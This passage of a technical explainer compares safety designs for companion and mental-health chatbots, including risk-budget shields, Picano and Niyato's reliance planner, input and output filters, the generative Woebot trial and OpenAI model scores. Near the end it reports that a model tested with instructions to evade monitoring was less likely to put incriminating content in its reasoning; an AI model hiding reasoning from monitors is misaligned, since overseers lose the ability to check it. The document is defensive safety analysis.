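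The developer could subtract a penalty for risk from each reply's usefulness. With a penalty weight of 5, A scores 1 − 5 × 0.06 = 0.7 and B scores 0.575, so the app always chooses A. With a weight of 10, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.55, so it always chooses B. The choice switches from A to B at a weight of about 7.3. The best plan within the limit uses A once and B seven times, but no fixed weight reliably produces that plan if the app scores each turn separately. Under a penalty, a large enough gain in usefulness can also outweigh the harm.

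| Method | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Subtract a multiple of the risk from each reply's usefulness | The right multiple is hard to find, and usefulness can outweigh harm |
| Hard limit | Allow A at most once in eight turns | The same number applies to robust and vulnerable users |
| Action removal | Take A out of the app | Users for whom A is harmless lose it too |
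| Shield | Remove A only when choosing it would break the limit | The developer must know how replies affect users |

A limit on average cost can still permit a single act that causes grave harm. Suppose the developer assigns a cost of 1 to a flattering reply and 1,000 to information that helps someone harm themselves, and allows an average cost of 2 per conversation. Giving out such information in one conversation in 1,000 adds only 1 to the average, so the app can still meet the limit. Raising the cost of the act only reduces how often the limit permits it. The developer should instead impose a hard constraint by removing the act from the available actions. If a chatbot writes its replies freely, the developer must also have their wording checked.

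Averaging over users creates a similar problem. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, 2% of users were vulnerable. An app that harmed all of them and nobody else would meet a 2% limit. A separate limit for vulnerable users would prevent this, if the developer can identify them.

Sometimes no policy can meet the limit. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) begins by calculating the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from each state. In the example, always choosing B stays within the 10% limit for 21 turns, but harms 14% of users over 30 turns. The developer would then have to add a safer action, such as ending the session or bringing in a person, or else change the limit or withdraw the product.

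### Why a shield needs a memory

The original shields prevent any chance of reaching a bad state. They can do this by checking one action at a time, and they never block a policy that is already completely safe. This works well for a robot that must stay away from a ledge, but badly for a companion app, where almost any reply carries some small risk and the shield might allow only the most cautious one.

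Probabilistic shields allow some risk. Common versions block an action if it is much riskier than the safest one then available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these step-by-step checks do not keep the total risk within a limit, because many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable total. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain results.) In one test, a program had to serve requests without draining a battery, and the limit on the risk of failure was 5%. The program failed 47.9% of the time without a shield and just as often with a step-by-step one. A shield that took the history into account kept failures to 5.0% and still allowed 85% of actions.

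Even a shield with a memory has to block some acceptable behaviour. Suppose users are equally likely to arrive lonely or angry, each mood has one reply that always causes harm, and the limit on the probability of harm is an unrealistically high 50%. A policy that gives the harmful reply to only one of the two groups meets the limit, while a policy that gives it to both harms everyone. When the policy chooses the harmful reply for a lonely user, the shield has no information about how it would have treated an angry one. If the shield blocks the reply, it may be interfering with a policy that harms only lonely users and is therefore within the limit. If it allows the reply, it must block the harmful reply to angry users, which interferes with the policy that harms only them. Heck and colleagues prove that such cases exist for every limit between 0 and 100%, so no shield can always guarantee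 the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone.

One proposed compromise is an "optimistic" shield, which keeps a running tally of the extra risk a policy has taken and allows only the safest actions once the tally exceeds the limit. It never blocks an acceptable policy, but the total risk can still exceed the limit because the shield counts only the risks on the path that occurred. Another is a "pessimistic" shield, which assumes the highest possible risk on every other path. It guarantees the limit, but in tests it was about as restrictive as the original shields. For emotional harm, a developer should usually accept the extra restrictions, since an unnecessarily cautious reply does less damage than exceeding the risk limit.

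### When the safety check restarts every turn

A shield can also look ahead and allow an action if at least one sufficiently safe continuation exists. In the companion app, the check would look eight turns ahead and require at least a 90% chance of staying safe:

- A followed by seven Bs gives 0.94 × 0.995⁷ = 90.8%, so the plan passes.
- Two As and six Bs give 0.94² × 0.995⁶ = 85.7%, so the plan fails.

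The app may therefore choose A now, on the assumption that it will choose B for the next seven turns. But on the next turn, the check starts again with a new eight-turn window. If the state does not record the first A, the calculation is the same and A passes again. The app can choose A on every turn and never switch to the more cautious B. After 30 turns, only about 16% of users (0.94³⁰) remain safe, although every check required 90%.

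If A makes the user more vulnerable, tracking the user's state slows the accumulation of risk but doesn't limit the total. Suppose one A raises the risk of another from 6% to 8%. The chance of the user remaining safe through a second A and seven Bs would then be 0.92 × 0.995⁷ = 88.8%, and the check would reject A until the user recovered. But if one B were enough for recovery, the app could alternate between A and B, and only about 37% of users would remain safe after 30 turns.

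A cumulative risk budget limits the total risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues include the remaining allowance in the state, so the policy's choices can depend on how much risk is left. In the example, the allowance starts at 10%. After one A, the remaining allowance q has to satisfy 0.06 + 0.94q = 0.10, which makes q about 4.3%. A second A carries a 6% risk, so the shield blocks it. Seven Bs have a combined risk of 3.4%, so they are allowed. If the risks are correct, this method guarantees that the limit holds during both training and use.

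The budget also has to cover the right period. If the developer renewed a 10% budget every week and the app used all of it, fewer than 1% of users would remain safe after a year. A budget for the whole year avoids this, but a policy that uses it up in January can give only the most cautious replies for the rest of the year, even to users who need warmth. The developer could reserve part of the budget for each month, though this would make the policy less flexible.

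However, nobody knows the true risks of replies like A and B. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that works with a set of possible probabilities instead of exact ones. It ensures safety with high confidence if the set contains the true probabilities, and it becomes less restrictive as data narrow the set. This suits a machine that can repeat an action thousands of times, but harmful reliance may take months to develop, and a company can't ethically provoke it to improve its estimates.

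### Picano and Niyato's planner for emotional reliance

Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, apply these ideas to a chatbot whose users may become reliant on it. They divide the relationship into five stages:

1. The user treats the system as a tool.
2. The user attributes thoughts and feelings to it.
3. The user adapts their behaviour to the social role they see it in.
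4. Emotional attachment extends into the user's daily life.
5. The system displaces human relationships. Only this stage counts as harm.

At every turn, the planner chooses one of five strategies, and a language model writes a reply that follows it. Picano and Niyato gave each strategy a usefulness score and a pressure, which pushes the user towards later stages if positive and earlier ones if negative.

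| Strategy | Pressure | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce companionship | +2 | 1.00 |
| Validate neutrally | +1 | 0.80 |
| Stay on the task | 0 | 0.60 |
| Challenge the user's claims | −1 | 0.45 |
| Redirect the user to human relationships (the fallback) | −2 | 0.25 |

The planner can't observe the stage directly. It keeps a belief, which is a probability for each stage, and updates it from four cues in the user's messages. These are attributing an inner life to the system, treating it as a social partner, disclosing something vulnerable, and neglecting human relationships. The update multiplies the previous probability of each stage, adjusted for the effect of the last reply, by how often the observed cues occur at that stage. For example, suppose the planner puts the chance of stage 4 at 30% and of stage 3 at 70%. The user then mentions cancelling plans with a friend, and such remarks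 occur in 40% of messages at stage 4 but only 10% at stage 3. The new probability of stage 4 is

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 63%.

People react differently to the same reply, so the planner uses three candidate models of each user. The models differ in how easily the user becomes attached and recovers, and in how reliably the cues reveal the user's stage. The planner keeps a separate belief about the stage for each model. It may choose a strategy only if at least one sequence of replies starting with that strategy keeps the risk of harm over the next eight turns within the tolerance under all three models.

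Checking every possible sequence would be slow, because there are 25 two-step plans but 78,125 seven-step plans. Picano and Niyato avoid this by making two assumptions. The first is that a user at a later stage is at least as likely as a user at an earlier stage to be at a later stage on the next turn. The second is that one strategy is the most protective for every user at every stage. The planner can then complete a partial plan with that strategy. If the result is too risky, every other way of completing that partial plan will be too.

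The second assumption is doubtful for real users. Redirecting someone to their family may help a student who has drifted away from friends, but it could isolate a person whose family is abusive. For that person, the supposedly safest continuation might be one of the worst, and the check would approve risky actions by relying on a fallback that doesn't work.

Several strategies may pass the check. The planner gives each acceptable plan a weight that rises with its chance of staying safe and its usefulness, then chooses the opening strategy whose plans have the largest total weight. A strategy that leads to many good plans can therefore be chosen over one that leads to a single excellent plan, which is sensible because the user's reactions may rule out the excellent plan. A neural network trained on sampled plans estimates the totals so that the planner doesn't have to add up the weights during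 a conversation. With a 5% tolerance, the network's estimates led to the same choice as the exact calculation in every test state for two-step plans and in 93% of test states for seven-step plans.

### How the planner performed in simulation

Picano and Niyato simulated 600 users, 200 at each of three levels of susceptibility, for 30 turns each. The results below are for two-step plans with a tolerance of 5%.

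| System | Users harmed | Average usefulness | Turns redirecting to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest usefulness score | 99.83% | 1.000 | 0% |
| Imitation of deployed chatbots | 67.67% | 0.757 | 10.3% |
| Crisis detector | 4.33% | 0.670 | 44.0% |
| Filter using only the latest message | 2.67% | 0.665 | 27.7% |
| Filter with memory | 3.33% | 0.675 | 20.9% |
| Planner | 2.67% | 0.670 | 18.4% |

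The planner and the simple message filter each harmed 16 of the 600 simulated users and were almost equally useful. The planner redirected users less often, which real users might appreciate, but this is a small advantage for a system with three user models and a trained network.

With seven-step plans, the planner harmed only one user (0.17%), but its average usefulness fell from 0.670 to 0.624. The two-step planner probably took more risks because it evaluated each reply as though six turns of redirection would follow the two it had planned, but then planned again on the next turn and often chose something else. The seven-step planner assumed only one turn of redirection, so it counted more of the risks it was likely to take later. A filter with memory came close to even this result, harming 0.50% of users with a usefulness of 0.619.

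With a 5% tolerance, the planner's lead over the filter with memory was small for both plan lengths. It was large with seven-step plans and a 20% tolerance, where the planner harmed 2.83% of users and the filter harmed 13.83%. When Picano and Niyato halved the protective effect of redirection, the planner clearly beat the filter at every tolerance. With two-step plans and a 5% tolerance, for example, the planner then harmed 2.67% of users and the filter harmed 17.83%, at nearly the same usefulness. A chatbot can wait for signs of trouble and react if it can easily reverse growing attachment, but otherwise it has to avoid trouble earlier. A company should therefore measure how well redirection works before it decides whether planning is worthwhile.

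A simpler shield, which always chose the most useful strategy that passed the check, harmed 16.67% of users over 30 turns with a tolerance of 10%. Restarting the check could explain some of this harm, because the tolerance applied to eight turns at a time and the total could exceed it. But it may not explain all of it, because on some turns no strategy passed the check. With a 5% tolerance, this happened on 21% of the simple shield's turns and 5% of the planner's. The simple shield still did far better than the app that chose A every time, probably because it tracked the user's stage.

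All of these users were simulated, and some of the most important numbers were assumptions. Picano and Niyato set the chance of moving up a stage after a neutral reply at 6%, before adjusting for susceptibility, because they found no published figure. They also assumed that a reinforcing reply makes moving up 7.4 times as likely, citing Moore and colleagues. But the figure in that study describes how chatbots behaved, not how quickly users become reliant. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages.

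Taken at face value, the two numbers give a user a 44% chance of moving up a stage with every companionable reply. At that rate, a typical user could go from asking for practical help to abandoning friends in about ten messages, which is hard to believe. This high rate also helps explain why the system that always reinforced companionship harmed nearly everyone.

The 67.67% for the imitation of deployed chatbots therefore does not estimate the harm done by real ones. The imitation chose a reinforcing or validating reply 70% of the time, a share based on the conversations studied by Moore and colleagues. Those conversations came from 19 people who had reported harm, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The usefulness scores are also debatable. Companionship scores four times as high as redirection, but Kirk and colleagues found that participants considered relationship-seeking replies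 no more helpful than relationship-avoiding ones.

The planner had advantages that it would lack in a real product. Its candidate models were all within 25% of each simulated user's assumed profile. Picano and Niyato used 1,500 messages written by a language model to estimate how often the cues occur at each stage. They also tested cue detection on 177 real messages, but other language models supplied the reference labels. Even in the simulation, the planner's top estimate of the stage was wrong on 44% of turns. The low harm despite these errors is encouraging, but a real user could differ from all three models, and the guarantee would then no longer apply.

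### SAFE_DTx and limits in adaptive treatment

Developers can write many of the limits for a treatment program without modelling a relationship. *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a design for digital therapeutics, software programs that deliver treatment. One part predicts how the patient will respond to each possible exercise and estimates how certain that prediction is. It might predict with 90% confidence that a relaxation exercise will lower stress by 2 points out of 10 within an hour. A separate planner first removes every exercise that breaks a rule written by medical experts, then chooses the remaining exercise with the best predicted response.

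For example, the rules could forbid intense exercises for a patient who reports severe fatigue. If the prediction is too uncertain, the program uses its lowest-risk treatment and alerts a clinician. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the program can only escalate. Keeping the rules separate from the prediction model lets clinicians inspect them without understanding the model, and prevents a bad prediction from disabling a rule. The rules still depend on the patient's reports, so someone who hides their fatigue may get the intense exercise.

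Rim tested the design on 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days. The reward was engagement, measured by whether patients completed the day's exercise. Rim compared the design with a fixed schedule and with a "greedy" policy that had no safety rules and always chose the action with the best past long-term results.

| Policy | Exercises completed | Completion rate | Unsafe days |
|---|---|---|---|
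| SAFE_DTx | 1,146 | 88.8% | 0% |
| Fixed schedule | 2,034 | 72.6% | 21.9% |
| Greedy | 2,098 | 41.1% | 51.7% |

Rim concludes that SAFE_DTx achieved the greatest total engagement. But if the counts are completed exercises, as they appear to be, SAFE_DTx had the highest completion rate and the lowest total. The percentages imply that it offered only about 1,290 exercises in 5,600 patient-days, compared with about 2,800 for the fixed schedule. Offering fewer exercises may be right for exhausted patients, but it could also mean that some patients get too little treatment, which a count of unsafe days would not reveal.

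Rim's account of the fixed schedule is also inconsistent, because it describes no explicit safety incidents while the results list 1,227 unsafe days. The absence of unsafe days under SAFE_DTx is less impressive because the simulation favored cautious policies by making sudden drops in mood more likely when exercises were too frequent or intense. Rim presents the simulation as a check that the design can work and does not claim that it helps patients.

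Researchers have tried simpler limits on real people, such as the spider program's small steps and the bounds on the probability of sending a prompt in the Oralytics and MiWaves trials. These limits don't rely on a forecast of how a user will feel in a month, so they still work when such a forecast is wrong. But they also don't depend on whether a permitted prompt encourages someone to see friends or to keep talking to the app.

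Rim suggests introducing the more ambitious design in stages. Developers would first run it on records of past treatment, then let it make recommendations for clinicians to review, and only then let it act by itself in a randomised trial. A companion app could start similarly, by recording which replies a planner would have blocked while the existing safeguards stay in place. Following users for several months would show whether those replies came before growing reliance, and would let the developer replace the assumed 6% risk with a measured one.

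## Checking and replacing generated replies

A planner can limit a chatbot to suitable strategies, but a language model still has to put the chosen strategy into words. A model told to validate a user's feelings may agree that the user's life is hopeless. Nobody can list every safe sentence in advance, so developers have to check what users write, check what the model writes, or train the model to write better replies.

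### One message through the pipeline

Suppose a student writes to a companion app late at night, "Failed again. Can't face telling Mum. I'm done." Two days earlier, the student mentioned giving away a much-loved guitar. The message may only be about a failed exam, or it may be a sign of suicidal thinking.

The input check comes first. A small classifier takes a fraction of a second, but if it receives only the latest message, it has no information about the guitar. Giving it the whole conversation fixes this but slows the check down. A false alarm here affects every later step, because the system will treat an annoyed student as someone in danger. The developer must also decide whether the system should "fail open" (carry on without the check) or "fail closed" (stop until the check works again) if the classifier crashes. Failing closed would cut off every user during an outage, so it's better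 to treat unchecked messages as possibly risky and handle them more cautiously.

Next, the software selects a source for the reply, such as the ordinary model, a more careful one, prepared text or a person. OpenAI reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models. A more careful model may take longer to answer and may lack the first model's persona and notes. The sudden change of tone can feel like a rejection to someone who has just confided in a familiar character. After a false alarm, the student gets a slow, formal reply to a complaint about an exam. If the routing software fails, the careful model is the safest default, as long as it can handle everyone's messages.

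The software can then add instructions to the prompt, for example to ask what the student means by "done". This takes almost no time, and a false alarm does little harm because the student can answer that they meant the exam. However, the persona and the earlier conversation can outweigh the new instructions, so the model may not follow them. This failure is easy to overlook because nothing crashes and the log shows that the software added the instructions.

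Generation usually takes the most time. In a long conversation, the app may drop or summarise the earliest messages to stay within the model's limit, and the mention of the guitar may be lost. An overcautious model can also refuse a harmless request, which has the same effect as a false alarm. The app needs prepared text to show if the model returns nothing.

The output check examines the finished reply. Chatbots usually display words as the model produces them, so the app must either hold the reply until the check is complete or risk withdrawing text the student has already read. The check needs the conversation as well as the reply, because "You're allowed to stop" is kind advice about retaking an exam but dangerous to someone who wants to die. A crude filter can block the best reply, because asking directly about suicide requires some of the same words as a harmful answer. If the check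 stops working, it makes sense to fail closed and block the reply, since the app can show the fallback instead.

The app then releases the reply, has the model rewrite it, or replaces it. Rewriting preserves more of the conversation than a replacement but takes at least one more call to the model. It can also make a harmful reply more likely to get through. Suppose the model misreads the student so badly that 90% of its drafts are harmful, and the check misses 5% of harmful drafts. If the app uses the fallback after one rejected draft, the chance of the student getting a harmful reply is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5%. If the model may write up to three drafts, and the check rejects each with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, the chance is

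4.5% × (1 + 0.855 + 0.855²) = 11.6%.

Each retry increases the chance that a harmful reply will pass the check. A retry is fine for a formatting error, but after a serious safety failure the app should use the fallback immediately.

False alarms also add up over a conversation. If the input check flags 2% of harmless messages and the output check blocks 1% of harmless replies, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 harmless exchanges is 60%, assuming errors are independent.

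### Fixed text and the generative Woebot trial

The simplest design stops generating text when it detects a risk. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of such chatbots. When the software in one study, by Vossen and colleagues, detects suicidality or self-harm, it bypasses ChatGPT and sends prewritten text that directs the user to crisis lines. Anian's gate works similarly. Clinicians can approve all of the prewritten text beforehand, but the student may get a list of phone numbers without anyone asking what happened. If the detector misses the risk, the student gets an ordinary generated reply.

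The chatbot Clare deliberately flags too much content so that people can review it. It also blocks further use of the app when it detects a safety concern. A low threshold for flagging is sensible when only the reviewers have to deal with the false alarms, but using the same threshold for blocking would shut out many users who were in no danger.

Olisaeloka and colleagues considered Woebot's safety pipeline the most fully described of those they reviewed. Woebot guides users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, such as questioning a negative thought. Its established version followed written rules. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, tested a version in which a language model wrote some of the messages. In that version, each typed message went through several checks:

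1. A classifier looked for concerning language, meaning clear intent to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of harm. Flagged messages never reached the language model, and the app offered the user helplines.
2. A second classifier looked for off-topic messages, including gibberish and commands to forget earlier instructions. The app steered these users back to the exercise.
3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
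4. A content filter from Microsoft, which hosted the model, checked both the prompt and the reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm.
5. The app's own software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

The student's message might have passed the first check, because "I'm done" does not express a clear intent.

Before the trial, testers used the app while playing 42 invented personas, each with a name, age, mental-health history, life situation, current mood and three negative thoughts. They found no violations. A sample of 42 is too small to rule out violations for up to about 7% of users, even if real users had resembled these personas.

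The trial took place in late 2023 and randomly assigned 160 US adults to use the generative version (81 people) or the rules-based one (79) for two weeks. It excluded anyone with suicidal plans or intent, or a suicide attempt in the previous year. Afterwards, two members of the study team reviewed each of the 2,207 generated replies. They found none that gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

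The reviewers recorded four replies as undesired behaviour. Three were in Spanish, all to one user in a single session. Campellone and colleagues give the example of a user who answered a prompt with "bien". The fourth went to a user who had written only that they felt "hungover". The app replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories."

The hangover reply is the most worrying of the four because it could encourage someone with a drinking problem. It passed every check because no rule covered cheerful guesses about a user's drinking. The three Spanish replies were harmless, but they are a reason to test whether the classifiers and the banned-word list work in Spanish. The results section counts all four as outside the predefined rules and reports a 100% success rate, while the limitations section calls the Spanish replies a "guardrail break". Counting them as failures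 would lower the rate only to 99.9%, but a bad reply can go undetected if no rule covers it.

The review also can't show whether any of the filters helped, or which ones. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many replies the filters blocked, so the model may have written few bad ones for them to block. They suggest testing the system with individual layers removed. The review covered what the app wrote, so it did not measure how many at-risk users the first classifier missed. Despite the trial's exclusions, that classifier flagged at least one message from roughly a quarter of the generative group, and the paper does not report how many flags were correct.

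The filters did not obviously worsen users' experience. Satisfaction was similar in both groups, and users confirmed that the generative version had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the rules-based one. The trial was too small to show that the two versions were equally safe or good.

### Checking against fixed limits

Checking is easier when the output is a short list of numbers. *Motion-to-Response Content Generation* (Lee, 2026) describes a system that takes a voice recording and adjusts sound, images and short messages to the speaker's emotion. It could be used in children's media and therapy, among other areas. One component classifies the emotion, another chooses one of four responses (empathy, soothing, play or amplifying a good mood), and a third sets values such as tempo, volume and brightness. A safety component then checks the result against limits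 for the user's age and level of stimulation and a list of forbidden content. If it breaks a rule, the system generates a new one, and after a set number of failures it uses default safe content.

With the safety component, 100% of the outputs complied with the rules, compared with 87.3% without it. The check added only about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. But if the default content follows the rules, a system that uses it whenever everything else fails will always reach 100%. The result therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but does not show that the limits are right for children or that the content suits the person using it.

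The emotion component was right 73% of the time when choosing among four emotions, and 61% on recordings from a different dataset. If it mistook a frightened child for a happy, excited one, the system would respond with a faster tempo and a brighter display, which could be the wrong response even if it complied with every limit.

Two of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Without the safety component, 12.7% of outputs broke a rule, but with it only 1.6% needed regenerating. Lee does not explain the gap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

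### Guiding the reply instead of replacing it

*Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes Auri, a pet-like messaging-app companion that keeps talking to the user when it detects a risk. A keyword search and several language-model classifiers look for extreme emotion, danger and over-dependence. When they detect a problem, the software adds instructions for Auri to reassure the user, remind them of their own ability to act, and refer them to professional help. The user would still get a warm reply in Auri's usual voice.

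Auri combines its classifiers' results "via consensus", and the share of risky messages it catches depends heavily on how many classifiers must agree. If three classifiers each catch 90% of risky messages and their errors are independent, requiring two to agree catches 97%, while requiring all three catches only 73%. Qin and colleagues do not specify the number Auri requires. They also describe a "safety space" that limits all outputs, but the published algorithm for it only produces more instructions for the model. As described, nothing checks whether the finished reply follows them.

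Another approach is to have the model plan its reply before writing it. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ETHICMIND*, the same language model performs three steps at every turn:

1. It sorts the conversation into one of six categories of ethical risk, describes the user's emotion in a short phrase, and writes a few relevant rules of thumb.
2. It plans a strategy. On the first turn, it picks one from a short list for that category, and on later turns it writes its own.
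3. It writes the reply from the analysis and the plan.

For the student, the analysis might be "ashamed and exhausted", and the plan might be to acknowledge the shame and ask what "done" means before giving advice. A developer could check this plan before the model writes a reply, which is easier than judging a finished one. However, a mistake in the first step carries through to the later steps. EthicMind's categories mostly concern wrongdoing, and none is specifically for suicidal thinking. If a desperate user admitted to taking illegal drugs, the system could choose the strategy "legal consequences".

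*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a second agent, EmoGuard, to monitor the chatbot. After every three turns, EmoGuard's components assess the user's emotions, look for distorted thinking and suggest how to continue. A manager component condenses this into advice for the chatbot. EmoGuard can detect a pattern that develops over several messages and doesn't have to run before every reply. But if the student wrote just after an assessment, the chatbot would send three replies before getting new advice, and it might not follow it.

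These three designs and Woebot's were tested in very different ways:

| Design | Study | Test users | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response to detected risk (Woebot) | Campellone and colleagues | 81 adults using the generative version | Two study team members per reply | None of 2,207 replies broke the four rules |
| Instructions added on detection (Auri) | Qin and colleagues | 96 people aged 18–26 | The participants | 42 of them rated its emotional effect 3.67 out of 5, against 3.24 for a simpler chatbot |
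| Strategy planned before writing (EthicMind) | Deng and colleagues | A simulated user in 298 dialogues | GPT-4o, Claude and three people | With GPT-4o, people preferred it in 70% of dialogues and the plain model in 20% |
| Second agent (EmoGuard) | Qiu and colleagues | Simulated patients | A depression questionnaire completed by the simulated patients | Clinically significant worsening fell from 9.4% to 0% with one character and from 4.2% to 0% with another |

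Auri's result provides no evidence about its safety layer. Participants used Auri for one or two weeks and rated how coherent and emotionally supportive it seemed. The simpler chatbot also had safety features, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of Auri's. Some participants liked it when Auri complained or seemed vulnerable, and one said that its bad luck made their own life seem less bad. Complaints and vulnerability may make a companion more believable, but a companion that seems to need its user could encourage the over-dependence that its classifiers are supposed to detect.

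EthicMind provides better evidence that planning improves replies. With planning, GPT-4o's average score, apparently out of 10, rose from 7.60 to 7.90 when GPT-4o was the judge and from 6.88 to 7.22 when Claude was. Claude's scores matter because GPT-4o may favour its own writing. The human judges agreed with one another only moderately. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B, where they preferred EthicMind in 53% of dialogues and the plain model in 40%.

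The gains were less consistent for conversations about habits or actions that harm a person's well-being, the category closest to self-harm. GPT-4o scored higher with EthicMind than without it, but both newer Llama models scored slightly lower. The simulated user only reworded messages from existing dialogues without changing their intent, so the test could not show whether better replies would help a person feel better.

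Deng and colleagues conclude that removing the planner does the most damage, but their overall scores support this for only one of the three models. For GPT-4o, removing the emotion analysis lowered the score by 0.22, compared with 0.12 for removing the planner. A developer who can't run all three steps might therefore prioritise the emotion analysis. The full system uses three model calls and about 1,571 tokens (pieces of text) per turn, compared with 205 tokens for GPT-4o alone. Deng and colleagues suggest using it only for riskier messages, which would require a reliable way to detect them.

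The improvement with EmoGuard is much less certain. Qiu and colleagues chose two chatbot characters, a domineering chief executive and a demon, because 29.2% and 8.3% of simulated patients had become significantly more depressed after talking to them in an earlier run. In the new run, these rates were 9.4% and 4.2% before EmoGuard was added. About two thirds of the total fall for the chief executive therefore occurred without EmoGuard. If the demon was again tested in 24 conversations, 4.2% represents one conversation.

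GPT-4o played the patients and filled in the questionnaire before and after each chat. The questionnaire asks about symptoms over the previous two weeks, so a real person's answers should barely change after ten rounds of conversation. The test may still help find cruel or discouraging replies, but it doesn't measure how much EmoGuard would reduce depression in people.

Olisaeloka and colleagues write that comprehensive safety designs appeared to outperform simpler ones. One chatbot in their review, HopeBot, relied mainly on prompts and missed simulated suicidal messages, which is a good reason not to rely on prompts alone. But the 21 studies used different chatbots, users and measures, so we can't tell from them which combination of layers works best.

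### Training the model itself

Training can improve a model's replies without adding a separate detector or a delay, and the model can use all of the conversation available to it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model from August 2025 with its October 3 update. The mental-health score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, and the emotional-reliance score from 0.507 to 0.976.

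The metric, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that another language model judges not to break OpenAI's policies, so a dull or unhelpful reply can count as a success. The mental-health test covers signs of delusions, psychosis and mania, while separate tests cover self-harm. The two August scores have asterisks because OpenAI created these tests after the August model launched and then ran them on it.

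OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the scores do not reflect ordinary conversations. This also favours the new model, because the tests focus on the old model's known weaknesses and may miss new ones that the update introduced. Even so, failures on the mental-health test fell from 73% to 7%, a drop too large to dismiss.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it published another set of scores for the August and October models alongside those for the new one:

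| Test | August, first report | October, first report | August, later report | October, later report | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 |

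The large mental-health improvement appears in both reports. In the later report, the gain on emotional reliance is smaller, mainly because the August model scored much higher than in the earlier one, and the gain on self-harm intent disappears. Differences of a few hundredths between reports are therefore weak evidence that a model has changed.

GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October model on both of the new tests. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, failed even more often, at 31.6% and 21.5%. A company can lose some of its safety gains when it replaces a model, and users of the same product may get different protection depending on which model answers. An external filter can stay in place when the model changes.

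OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses a "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words. OpenAI ran its main tests without external safeguards and found that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every safety evaluation. OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in earlier system cards because the tests, policies and graders have changed. Astra's results therefore don't measure OpenAI's progress since the 0.926 score of October 2025.

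The newer tests address two weaknesses of the older metric. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, so it did not improve just by refusing more often. OpenAI also tested conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, and Astra did much better than earlier models. For users under 18, Astra improved on emotional reliance and self-harm, but OpenAI ran those tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, so the results may reflect those protections as well as the model's training.

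### Why the model and the filter can miss the same thing

Combining a trained model with an external filter gives strong protection if the two make different mistakes, but they may make the same mistakes if they work from the same text. For example, if neither receives the message about the guitar, both may interpret "I'm done" as a remark about the exam.

A similar problem can arise when a company uses one policy to train its model, write its filter and grade its tests. If the policy overlooks a kind of harm, the model may produce it, the filter may allow it, and the reply may pass the tests. Woebot's hangover reply got through because of this kind of gap. Using one supplier for several components adds to the risk. Woebot's replies, its off-topic classifier and one of its content filters all relied on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

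Training a model can also make an unchanged filter less effective. Suppose a filter catches 98% of obviously bad replies and 58% of subtly bad ones. If 80% of the model's bad replies are obvious, the filter catches 90% of all bad replies. If retraining then removes most of the obvious ones, so that they make up only 20% of the remaining bad replies, the filter catches 66%.

If the same retraining reduces bad replies from 70% to 7% of hard cases, the share that gets past the filter falls from 7% to 2.4%. Retraining is worthwhile, but a developer who assumed that the filter still caught 90% of bad replies would expect only 0.7% to get past it. Developers should therefore retest the filter on the new model's mistakes each time they change the model.

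Training a filter on different data from the chat model can make them less likely to share mistakes. According to *Beyond Simulations*, the mental-health app Ash has a risk classifier that was trained on real use and has no access to the chat model's outputs or internal state. A filter could also check the model's written reasoning, which may contain clues that the reply does not. This reasoning may become less useful to check. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, although these findings come mostly from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

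Developers can also give the filter information that the chat model lacks, such as a note about the guitar from an earlier conversation.

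## Responding when a risk is detected

Suppose the filter does have the note about the guitar, and it flags the student who wrote "I'm done". The system then has to decide how strongly to respond. Showing a helpline number and continuing the conversation may be too little, but messaging the student's mother would be far too much if the student only meant the exam.

### A graded response

Saltz and Leibowicz point out that suicidal risk isn't binary, and that a person can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation. A system with only two settings, normal and emergency, can't follow such changes. A developer could use five levels instead:

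| Level | What the system does | Moves up when | Returns to normal when |
|---|---|---|---|
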